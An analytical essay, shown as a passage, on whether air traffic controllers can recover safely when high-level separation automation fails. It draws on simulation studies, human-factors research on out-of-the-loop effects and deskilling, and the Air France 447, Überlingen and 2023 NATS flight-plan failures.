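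Denser traffic creates more pairs of aircraft that could come into conflict, and a controller has to deal with all of them. It doesn't change how fast a head-on pair closes. In *Transforming the NAS*, NASA's Erzberger put the maximum number of aircraft that a controller can safely monitor in one sector at about 15. The number of pairs among *n* aircraft is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so 15 aircraft make 105 pairs. Tripling the traffic to 45 aircraft makes 990 pairs, more than nine times as many.

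Most pairs of aircraft never come near each other, but if the routes and altitudes stay similar, the number of conflicts should rise roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. The table is based on illustrative assumptions that a sector with 15 aircraft produces four conflicts in half an hour and that a controller working by hand needs 60 seconds for each.

| Aircraft in sector | Pairs | Conflicts in half an hour | Average time between conflicts | Share of controller's time |
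|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 4 | 7 min 30 s | 13% |
| 30 | 435 | 17 | 1 min 49 s | 55% |
| 45 | 990 | 38 | 48 s | 126% |

On these figures, one controller can keep up with at most about 40 aircraft, or 28 if each conflict takes two minutes. The real limits would be lower, because these leave no time for handovers, radio calls or anything else.

Conflicts also arrive at uneven intervals, and while the controller resolves one, the time left to resolve the others runs down. Suppose three pairs of aircraft are each 131 seconds from a loss of separation when the automation fails. The controller takes 30 seconds to understand what has happened and then 60 seconds to resolve each conflict. The first pair is safe after 90 seconds, with 41 to spare. Resolving the second conflict would take until 150 seconds and the third until 210, so both pairs lose separation.

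A slow takeover makes the queue longer. With 45 aircraft, a controller who needs two minutes to form a picture of the traffic would start with two or three conflicts already waiting. Even if each conflict took only 40 seconds to solve, clearing that backlog would take about ten minutes, because new conflicts would arrive almost as fast as the controller could solve them. With 15 aircraft, there would usually be no backlog.

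Dividing the sector among several controllers would help if the centre had spare staff and working positions, but Erzberger points out that this has limits. Controllers need enough room to manoeuvre aircraft, and smaller sectors require more coordination with neighbouring ones. In the minutes after a failure, controllers would have to do that coordination while each was still learning a new piece of airspace.

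### Simulations at two and three times the traffic

In *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, Homola (2008) tested the part of this argument about traffic in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The nine participants were four retired controllers, four recent aviation graduates who flew light aircraft, and a student preparing for controller training. Each handled two sectors alone for half an hour at a time, with about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft present. The scenarios contained about 8, 32 and 72 conflicts respectively, though one of the two busiest ended up with 61.

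In some runs, participants worked out solutions by hand, using a tool that let them test a new route before sending it. In others, they could also ask an algorithm for a solution. Homola then ran the same traffic with the algorithm alone. The table shows the average number of losses of separation per run.

| Traffic | By hand | With the algorithm's help | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the time | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
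| Double | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Triple | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

Participants working by hand coped with the traffic levels of the time, began to struggle when traffic doubled, and were overwhelmed when it tripled, with nearly one loss of separation a minute. They abandoned four runs, all by hand at triple traffic. One retired controller quit both of their runs under those conditions, and Homola left that person out of most of the analysis, so the average of 28 losses of separation may be too low.

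The participants' job was in several ways easier than a controller's would be after a failure. Software found every conflict for them with perfect accuracy, up to 12 minutes ahead. They sent instructions by data link and only had to resolve conflicts. They were also in charge from the start, so they never had to take over from automation. But their job was harder in other ways, because fewer than half had been controllers and traffic kept arriving for the full half hour, whereas a real centre would have reduced the inflow. The steep rise in conflicts was an assumption Homola built into the experiment, not a finding. It was based on earlier research which held that tripling traffic multiplies conflicts by nine.

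The results also suggest roughly how fast people can work. If every loss of separation at triple traffic was a conflict that nobody solved in time, participants dealt with about 39 conflicts in half an hour, or one every 46 seconds. Someone handling only one of the two sectors would have faced roughly half the conflicts, perhaps 34. That person might just have kept up, with perfect conflict detection and nothing else to do, but I would not base a safety case on that possibility.

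Later work at NASA returned to double traffic and gave the automation more to do. In *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013), five FAA managers with current radar ratings each ran a sector that peaked at well over 30 aircraft. The automation solved routine conflicts itself and passed the rest to the controller. It could display a conflict ten minutes ahead but could not act alone until eight minutes ahead, so a controller might have two minutes to look at the problem first. The arrangement worked well, and the controllers used it in quite different ways. But the automation was working as intended, so the results don't show how the same people would have managed without it.

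In *Gamification* (Badea, 2021), sixteen participants supervised fully automated control until it failed and they had to separate the traffic by hand. Supervisors who had an extra task to keep them engaged did not control the traffic significantly better or worse after the failure than those who did not. The experiment did not compare traffic levels.

Risk models have come somewhat closer to the panel's idea. In *Assessment of System Safety Risks for NextGen Concepts and Technologies*, Hemm, Lee and colleagues (2012) included response times and failures in their model of two automated systems, one based on Erzberger's design. Their first results showed that tactical conflict detection and resolution, which handles conflicts only minutes away, depends critically on time. The abnormal conditions they analysed were partial, such as one aircraft's transponder failing.

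None of these studies measured how long people take to recover when the whole system fails without warning while they are supervising double or triple traffic. That experiment would test the panel's argument directly. Homola's results are good evidence that triple traffic is too much for one person to separate by hand, but the effect of supervising that much traffic beforehand remains a prediction.

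### Where the argument is weaker

The panel's worst case occurs only if airlines use all the new capacity and the automation fails without warning when traffic needs immediate attention, but neither condition is inevitable.

The panel acknowledged that automation could raise capacity without raising density, for example by spreading out aircraft that would otherwise bunch together. If a centre capped traffic at today's level, the time available to recover would not shrink, and only the effects on the controller would remain. In the worked example, a controller who took twice as long over each conflict would still spend only 27% of the time on them. A slow supervisor could still react too late to a single pair of fast-closing aircraft, but the queue of conflicts would no longer be a problem. But a cap gives up much of the capacity that makes the automation worth buying.

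Real growth is likely to fall in between. Homola used triple traffic because of a forecast that US traffic would triple by 2025, but traffic has come nowhere near tripling. The European forecast for 2050 is about 45% above the 2019 peak, which would roughly double the number of pairs of aircraft in each sector if nothing else changed. But recovery depends on the number of aircraft per controller, which could rise faster than the number of flights because European planners also want each controller to cover a wider area.

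How the automation has arranged the traffic when it fails matters at least as much as how dense the traffic is. In Erzberger's design, the software keeps a planned path for every aircraft and checks that the paths stay clear of one another for at least 5 minutes, and usually 10. If the software stopped, the aircraft could keep flying those paths. The head-on pair would not have been on course to meet, because the software would have moved one of them earlier. A controller would have at least 300 seconds before the first conflict instead of 131, so even the controller who needed 150 seconds to recover would have at least 150 seconds left.

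This gives the controller more time but no extra capacity, so its value depends on how quickly the sector empties. Suppose that aircraft take 15 minutes to cross the sector and are evenly spread along their routes, and that neighbouring sectors stop sending new ones as soon as the failure occurs. Of 45 aircraft, 30 would remain after 5 minutes and 15 after 10. With 10 minutes of clear paths, the controller would inherit about as much traffic as controllers handle now, but with only 5 minutes it would be twice as much. Neighbouring sectors might also be unable to hold their traffic back if the same failure had hit them.

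The clear paths are also easy to disrupt. Under Erzberger's design, every change has to go through the software, which checks it against all the other paths. Once the software has stopped, nobody makes that check, so a controller's first instruction or a pilot's turn to avoid a storm could create a new conflict. And if the software was working from wrong data, the paths may never have been clear. Any fallback that relies on these plans would have to address both problems.

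Some failures reduce the available time in stages. Gariel and Feron (2008), in *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations*, modelled eight aircraft converging on a point near an airport at 200 knots when satellite-based tracking fails and less precise radar has to replace it. Each aircraft is surrounded by a circle that must not overlap another aircraft's circle. As the aircraft's position becomes less certain, the radius grows from 1.5 to 2.5 nautical miles over about 3.4 minutes, so two aircraft need 3 miles between them at the start and 5 at the end. On these figures, a pair flying 3.5 miles apart in single file would be too close after about 52 seconds, while a pair 5 miles apart would stay far enough apart without intervention.

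Gariel and Feron concluded that some traffic arrangements are easier to handle than others during such a failure, even when the required performance is the same. Planners could therefore preserve some of the available time by how they arrange traffic, without necessarily reducing the amount of traffic. However, an optimisation program generated the manoeuvres in the model, so the model can't show whether a controller would find them in time.

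The panel noted that an abrupt failure, such as a power cut, leaves little time to prepare but is easy to notice. A radar that gradually loses resolution may degrade for a long time before anyone notices, and an intermittent fault is hard to diagnose because engineers can't easily confirm what they suspect. An early call from the Master Plan's Level 4 automation would give people more time, but only in situations that trigger a call.

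## What experiments show about awareness and skill after automation fails

The National Research Council panel expected recovery time to rise with the level of automation, but it had no measurements from air traffic control to show by how much. Its reasoning goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on chemical plants and similar industries. The paper reports no experiment, but it describes two losses that researchers have been trying to measure ever since. People who supervise a machine lose track of the current situation within a shift, and over months and years they lose the skill to run it.

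### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave operators the ones they don't know how to automate. These include taking over when something abnormal happens, which is usually harder than routine work and comes with little warning. Automating the routine work also takes away the practice operators used to get from it.

Bainbridge describes how manual skill declines by comparing experienced and inexperienced operators moving a process to a new setting. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and sets the output swinging around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. The operator then has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their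 own clumsy correction.

Knowledge also fades. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute because people won't understand or remember much of it without practice.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. According to Bainbridge, operators keep in mind predictions and decisions they have already made, rather than raw readings, and these take time to build up. In manually controlled plants, some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas the controller in the previous section's head-on example had 131 seconds.

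Careful monitoring can't be relied on to keep this picture up to date, because even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the deviation is too large to control.

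The supervisor also has no good way to check the computer's decisions. If the computer was installed because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, a person can't verify its decisions as it makes them. At best, the supervisor can judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement the designers considered inadequate for the job.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connects this with the value people place on knowing they could take over. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on operator training.

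### Losing track within a shift

Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" when people who have been watching automation are slower and worse at taking over from it. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with students who made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Some students worked with more automation than others. Then the expert system failed and the students had to decide for themselves.

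Students who had used more automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to make decisions after the failure. On a scale from −1 to +1, where −1 means that every step up in automation went with a worse result, both relationships measured about −0.84. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People remember and understand a situation better when they have to work out a response, and the students with the most automation only had to read the answer.

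Arathi Sethumadhavan's later experiment with a simulated air traffic task (2009) fits this explanation. Participants' awareness fell as the automation did more of the work, and those with poorer awareness took longer to take control after it failed. The loss of awareness would matter much less for safety if people could still respond as quickly.

But the pattern isn't universal. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested different ways of dividing a dynamic control task between person and computer. Awareness and reported workload both tended to rise with automation, and performance after a failure was almost unrelated to the level of automation participants had used. Awareness may have risen because automation freed attention, which some people used to watch the situation more closely. In a control room, another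 task would usually compete for that attention.

Cañas, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Mental Workload in the Explanation of Automation Effects on ATC Performance*, offer a model of how this could affect controllers. They define mental workload as a ratio:

**mental workload = demanded resources ÷ available resources**

The demand comes from perceiving, understanding, predicting, deciding and responding, and it increases when two tasks interfere with each other. Most accounts of automation cover only this demand, the numerator of the ratio. Cañas and colleagues assume that automation also affects the denominator, the mental resources available to a controller.

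Suppose handling traffic by hand demands 6 units from a controller who has 10 available, a workload of 0.6. Automation cuts the demand to 2, but after a quiet hour the controller has only 5 units available, so the workload falls to 0.4. If the automation then fails, demand returns to 6 and the workload jumps to 1.2, more than the controller can handle, even though traffic is no heavier than under manual control. Cañas and colleagues add that the shock of a failure could cause panic and erratic behaviour. These predictions come from a computer simulation of a psychological model and still need testing on controllers.

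### Combining the experiments

Single experiments of this kind are small and their results conflict, so in 2014 a group of psychologists pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis. The group included Wickens, who had helped define the four functions of automation. They call the pattern they expected the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while everything works, but makes performance worse when the automation fails.

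Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by their results, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then calculated how closely this ranking followed the ranking by level of automation, using Kendall's tau, a statistic with the same scale from −1 to +1.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
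|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for them is uneven. The evidence that automation improves routine performance is solid. Of the nine experiments on breakdowns, five showed worse performance with more automation, three showed almost no relationship, and one tended toward better performance. The results for breakdowns and awareness were statistically significant only because the meta-analysts used one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible when the prediction is made in advance, but neither result would have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test.

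The meta-analysis bases its most practical conclusion on six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin group, two of whose members also worked on the meta-analysis. The correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, which would suggest a sharp boundary where the computer starts choosing an action, between Level 0 and Level 1 on the Master Plan's scale. This boundary makes psychological sense given what Endsley and Kiris found about passive processing, but two experiments are too few to set a limit for air traffic control.

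A correlation between rankings also doesn't measure the size of an effect. It would be the same whether more automation added half a second or a full minute to every takeover. The meta-analysis therefore can't provide the recovery times needed to calculate the margin between the time available and the time recovery takes.

### Experiments with working controllers

Nearly all the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) ran the only one with air traffic controllers. They simulated "free flight", a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes, and gave 20 experienced controllers a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft.

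When the tool was reliable, controllers performed better with it than without it (*p* = 0.01) and had a lower workload. In a second experiment, the tool was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict manually than with the tool. This difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.14). However, the unreliable tool always came last, when controllers had the most practice, so the order of the runs may have hidden part of the effect.

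The failure here was much milder than a loss of automated separation. The controllers were still responsible for the traffic, and the tool only pointed out conflicts. But this kind of failure is the hardest to notice, because a missing warning looks the same as no conflict.

The result is uncertain partly because the design was realistic. Metzger and Parasuraman are among the few researchers who have tested how people respond to a single failure, which gives only one observation per person. If 14 of 20 controllers found a conflict by hand and only 9 of another 20 found it with a faulty tool, the loss of safety would be serious, but a standard exact test would give a *p*-value of about 0.2.

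Scott Galster and colleagues (2001) studied monitoring without simulating a tool failure. Controllers watched simulated free flight, in which pilots kept themselves apart from other aircraft. In crowded airspace, the controllers had difficulty detecting conflicts and recognising when aircraft had manoeuvred to avoid each other. This is closer to the job of a Level 3 or Level 4 supervisor, because the pilots were making the decisions. A supervisor who can't tell whether a conflict is already being solved may intervene unnecessarily or wait when intervention is needed.

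### The dispute over realistic settings

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the laboratory results apply to skilled work. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they picked out the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants weren't students. One tested controllers, one tested airline pilots, and two tested military personnel, in one case on a task outside their expertise. They found little support for the trade-off in these four. The airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked, but one military group did worse. Only the controller study had measured performance after a breakdown, and the meta-analysts had scored its result as zero.

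That zero is weaker evidence than it appears. The ranking method counts a difference with a *p*-value of 0.14 as a tie, so the score did not reflect the controllers' tendency to do worse with the faulty tool. Jamieson and Skraaning had their own doubts about the method. Still, they were right that the meta-analysis had almost no evidence on how experts take over.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had eight licensed crews of three work through operating procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Across four conditions, a computer system did none, some or most of the steps.

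In each scenario, the crew first tested a set of pressure relief valves for about half an hour, and one valve stuck open. The plant later used the relief system twice, first because of a disturbance and again when the reactor shut down automatically. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant. Crews that had used more automation were no slower or worse at this. Situation awareness scores rose with automation, and this trend accounted for about 30% of their variation.

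Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- **What failed.** A valve failed, while the computer system that guided the crew kept working as designed. A better aid might well help people deal with a broken valve and still leave them helpless if the aid itself gave wrong instructions.
- **How awareness was measured.** After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
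- **The operators' own opinions.** The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher levels of automation, which is what the trade-off predicts.
- **Sample size.** Eight crews may be too few to detect a real difference.
- **No comparison with routine work.** Without a measure of performance while everything worked, the experiment couldn't test both halves of the trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Their best reply addressed sample size by adding two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. This gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and they again found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They gave the operators' opinions less weight because people may dislike automation when it is new. They justified the awareness measure as a way to avoid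 interrupting a realistic scenario, and pointed out that the meta-analysts had themselves accepted indirect signs of awareness, such as errors.

They argued that the stuck valve had in fact stopped the automation, because the conditions for its next step were never met. They developed this argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which holds that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Automation depends on sensors, equipment and other software, and if the function no longer works, it makes little difference to an operator which part has broken.

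This broader definition suits air traffic control. It covers the swapped callsigns described earlier, where every component may be working, but on bad data. But a stuck valve is an easier case, because the crews saw it stick during the test and their instruments continued to show the true state of the plant. A stuck valve resembles an aircraft that doesn't respond to a clearance while the controller's display is correct. If the software that separates aircraft used the wrong positions, the supervisor would have to discover that the main source of information was false.

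The nuclear experiment is therefore good evidence that more automation does not always make experts worse at handling trouble. It is much weaker evidence about experts who have to take over from automation that has itself gone wrong. Wickens and colleagues concede that how far the trade-off applies to real work remains an open question.

### Skill over months and years

None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure deskilling, which means losing a skill through lack of use or never acquiring it. To measure deskilling, researchers have to study people whose work has already changed.

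In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots used in routine and unusual situations, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised them.

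Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental side of manual flight, when they had to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, decide which navigational step came next or recognise that an instrument had failed. Those whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. This may be because staying mentally involved preserves skill, or because pilots who are weaker at these tasks find it harder to stay involved.

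Bainbridge had expected both manual and cognitive skills to decay, but the result supports only the expectation about cognitive skills. Those skills matter most to controllers, who have little manual skill to preserve because the physical part of their job is talking on the radio and entering data. Predicting where aircraft will go and recognising a faulty display are much closer to what the pilots found difficult. However, Casner and colleagues could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because they had no record of how the same pilots performed before they flew automated aircraft.

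*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) compared doctors' performance before and after four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The study compared this rate in examinations done *without* AI during the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

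Before, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Something other than lost skill might explain the lower adenoma detection rate. The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so any other change over the same period could have lowered the rate. The workload, for example, rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busy endoscopists may search less carefully. Even with AI, examinations found adenomas in only 25.3% of cases, below the rate before its introduction. A loss of skill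 that outweighed the AI's help would explain that, but so would a difference in patients or workload that affected every examination.

Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, especially as they still performed nearly half of their examinations without AI. If the AI did cause the decline, the endoscopists may have got into the habit of waiting for the marker instead of searching the whole image. Such a habit could form quickly and might also be quick to correct. Controllers working with high levels of automation would get far less unaided practice than these doctors, so both the habit and a real loss of skill could become worse.

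### Skills that newcomers never learn

The pilots and endoscopists had all learned to work without the automation first. Bainbridge was already worried that automated plants monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

Controllers who have lost a skill and controllers who never learned it can look the same during a failure, but they need different training. People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time, so a refresher may be enough for a veteran but not for a newcomer. Researchers can measure skill loss by testing veterans before and after automation arrives. To measure what newcomers never learned, researchers have to compare them with an earlier generation, which will differ in other ways too.

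Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025) that designers of AI tools often automate a person's analysis when they meant only to support it. The person then becomes a passive supervisor, who may reflect and learn less. They propose this mechanism without measuring how much newcomers fail to learn, but it matches what Bainbridge wrote about knowledge that develops only through use.

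If European air traffic control keeps to the Master Plan's timetable, controllers who qualify after 2035 will mostly approve the computer's solutions. By 2045, the target date for Level 4, everyone with less than ten years' experience will have learned the job this way. They will have practised manual separation only as much as their training provides.

A centre might not notice the change for years, because its older controllers could still handle a failure and help their colleagues. The risk would grow as the older controllers retired, even if the software and the traffic stayed the same.

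### From the laboratory to the control room

The National Research Council warned in 1997 that most knowledge about people and automation came from cockpits, with some from manufacturing and process control, and that not all of it would apply to controllers. That warning is still fair. There are now many studies of drivers, but they haven't produced a simple rule. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies reported many more glances away from the road under partial automation and others did not.

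Laboratory experiments probably make failures too easy to handle, because most include several in a session. Participants often miss the first failure and do better on the next ones, having learned that the automation can fail. Averaging over all the failures hides the poor response to the first, which is the only one many controllers would ever experience.

The kind of failure also matters. In the meta-analysis, performance after a breakdown meant taking over a task once the automation had stopped altogether, so it offers little evidence on whether people notice a wrong output that looks normal. Driving research has a similar gap. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies and found only two in which the failure came from how parts of the system worked together or from bad data passing between them.

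Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem in other respects. Experimenters usually schedule failures at random, so participants can't learn when to expect them. Real automation tends to have trouble under particular conditions, such as storms, and experienced staff learn to watch it more closely then. They also know ways to reduce their workload that a student with a few hours' training does not. But staff gain this kind of experience from failures that happen fairly often, and it helps little with the first failure of a new type.

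Research on AI oversight faces the same uncertainty. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list taking over from a failed system as one way human oversight can reduce harm, and say that a safe transfer requires enough situation awareness. They also say that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. They are most concerned about systems that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of human control.

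More reliable automation would make evidence about how controllers recover from failures harder to collect. Suppose that a centre's automation fails completely once every five years and that each controller supervises it for 1,500 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A given controller would be on duty for about one failure in six, or roughly one every 29 years. Many would retire without ever having taken over from the automation, and the centre would have almost no record of how well its controllers handle a failure.

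## Four failures in service and how the fallback held up

Because a single centre sees so few failures, most of the evidence from real operations comes from close study of single events. Each of the four events below strained a different fallback, which is whatever keeps an operation safe after the main system fails. The fallbacks were an airline crew, a lone controller, a duplicate computer and a team of remote helpers. Official investigators examined the two accidents and the British computer failure, but the main account of the Waymo stoppages comes from Waymo itself and deserves more caution.

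### Air France 447, June 2009

An Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The autopilot held its course and height, and the autothrust managed the engines. The flight-control computers also limited what the pilots could command, to prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain had left for a rest eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were in charge.

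According to the French accident investigation authority BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autothrust then disconnected too, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The blockage therefore removed the automation, a safeguard against pilot error and the speed readings the pilots needed to fly by hand. No cockpit message clearly indicated that the speeds disagreed.

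The fallback was the crew, who had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Pilots switch off the remaining automatic aids and set a nose angle and engine thrust known to keep the aircraft level, so they can fly for a while without knowing their speed. In this case the crew had to do very little. BEA simulated the first minute without the flying pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in nose angle and altitude.

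Instead, the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right within two seconds, and the flying pilot corrected with large stick movements and also pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other copilot noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings, read out warning messages and told his colleague several times to descend. Neither called for the procedure. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It lasted 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

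The original fault was already clearing up when the lasting stall warning began. The left-hand display had been showing the correct speed again for about 15 seconds. The pilots were dealing mainly with the results of their own inputs, much as Bainbridge had described for plant operators who can't tell a fault from the effects of their own clumsy correction.

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. He had not seen what led up to the fall. The stall warning had also become misleading. The computers discard readings of the wings' angle to the air when the measured speed drops below 60 knots, which stops the warning. When the pilot at the controls correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose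 up, which silenced it.

The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. The crew had much less time than that to recover. The aircraft left its safe range of speed and angle in under a minute, and BEA judged that by about 02:12 only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have regained control.

Lack of training explains at least as much of this as the out-of-the-loop problem does. The copilots had never practised manual flying or the airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had met stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Their simulator session on unreliable airspeed a few months before produced none of the many messages that appeared that night. It is more accurate to say that the pilots had never acquired these skills than that they had lost them.

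BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, the aircraft stayed within safe limits, and the crew later got the autopilot back. Apart from some deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. But there was no sign that any of the 13 crews had used the procedure, and four of them had not recognised the problem as unreliable airspeed.

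The safety assessment had assumed that crews would diagnose the failure quickly and apply the procedure, but in practice they had managed without it. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities knew about such events and saw no serious departures from the flight path, so they considered the risk under control. They worked on better probes and did not notice that crews weren't using the procedure.

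### Überlingen, July 2002

The controller at Überlingen had much less automation to begin with. He worked at the Swiss control centre in Zurich, which also handled a piece of German airspace near Lake Constance, and he separated the traffic himself. His computers matched radar tracks to flight plans, so each aircraft appeared with its callsign. They also gave him a visual conflict alert, timed to appear two minutes before two aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other at nearly the same height, and an audible alert when they reached that distance.

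Technicians disconnected the working main system from the controllers' screens that night to change how the centre divided its airspace. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes how the controller had no visual alert and no automatic matching of new tracks to callsigns from 21:18 UTC. After 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off too, and the backup telephone system had a fault. A memorandum stated that controllers would work in a fallback mode but didn't explain that the visual alert would be missing. The written information also didn't mention the telephones, and nobody warned the neighbouring centres.

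The fallback was one controller and an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. A second controller had gone to rest in a lounge out of earshot, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Two other people in the control room could have helped with the technical side, but nobody had told the controller why they were there. He also had to handle a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, which meant moving between two workstations with different radio frequencies and map scales. He spent a lot of time trying to telephone the airport.

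Meanwhile, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were heading for the same point at 36,000 feet. When the Tupolev's crew first called Zurich at 21:30:11, the two were about 64 miles apart. The controller then had 3 minutes and 38 seconds to give a routine descent instruction that would have preserved the required separation. He gave it at 21:34:49, one minute too late and 43 seconds before the collision.

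Any of the missing aids might have saved the Zurich controller that minute. Given the alert's settings, the visual warning should have appeared at about 21:33:00, leaving 49 seconds for a routine instruction. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert at 21:33:24 and began calling Zurich 12 seconds later, but eleven attempts failed. Zurich's audible alert was still connected and went off at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it.

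TCAS was the only remaining safeguard. Seven seconds after the controller started telling the Tupolev's crew to descend, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, as suggested by their flight manual, which described air traffic control instructions as the most important protection against collision. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

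EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. But ICAO's rules didn't make clear enough which instruction a crew should follow when TCAS and the controller gave conflicting ones. The BFU found the published rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

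In May 2001, a year before the collision, the same controller had misjudged the separation that two aircraft needed, also while working a sector alone. The company responded by adding a scale bar to the radar display to help controllers judge distances better, but it did not address the lack of a second controller to catch mistakes. On the night of the collision, the scale bar was among the features missing in the fallback mode.

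### The UK flight-plan failure, August 2023

The British failure on 28 August 2023 occurred in FPRSA-R, a system that processes flight plans rather than controlling aircraft. NATS, the company that provides most of the country's air traffic control, uses it to convert flight plans into a form its own computers can use before flights enter UK airspace. According to The Stack's *Legacy airlines exposing the tech meltdown behind bank holiday flight chaos*, the system had run continuously since September 2018 and processed more than 15 million plans.

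Then the software received a flight plan it could not process. Airport Industry-News' *UK Civil Aviation Authority to review of NATS technical failure* reports that the route included two places outside the UK with the same name. The software confused them and could not work out which part of the flight crossed the UK, so it put itself into maintenance mode and the backup took over. According to Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK's air traffic control outage*, the backup tried to process the same plan, failed at the same point and shut itself down in the same way.

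The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) calls this a major failure. According to Computer Weekly, NATS' investigators maintained that the primary system had not failed but had acted as programmed. Both descriptions are fair. Stopping is sensible if the alternative is to give a controller a wrong route. The mistake was to let one unreadable plan stop the processing of all the others, and then to pass that plan to an identical program.

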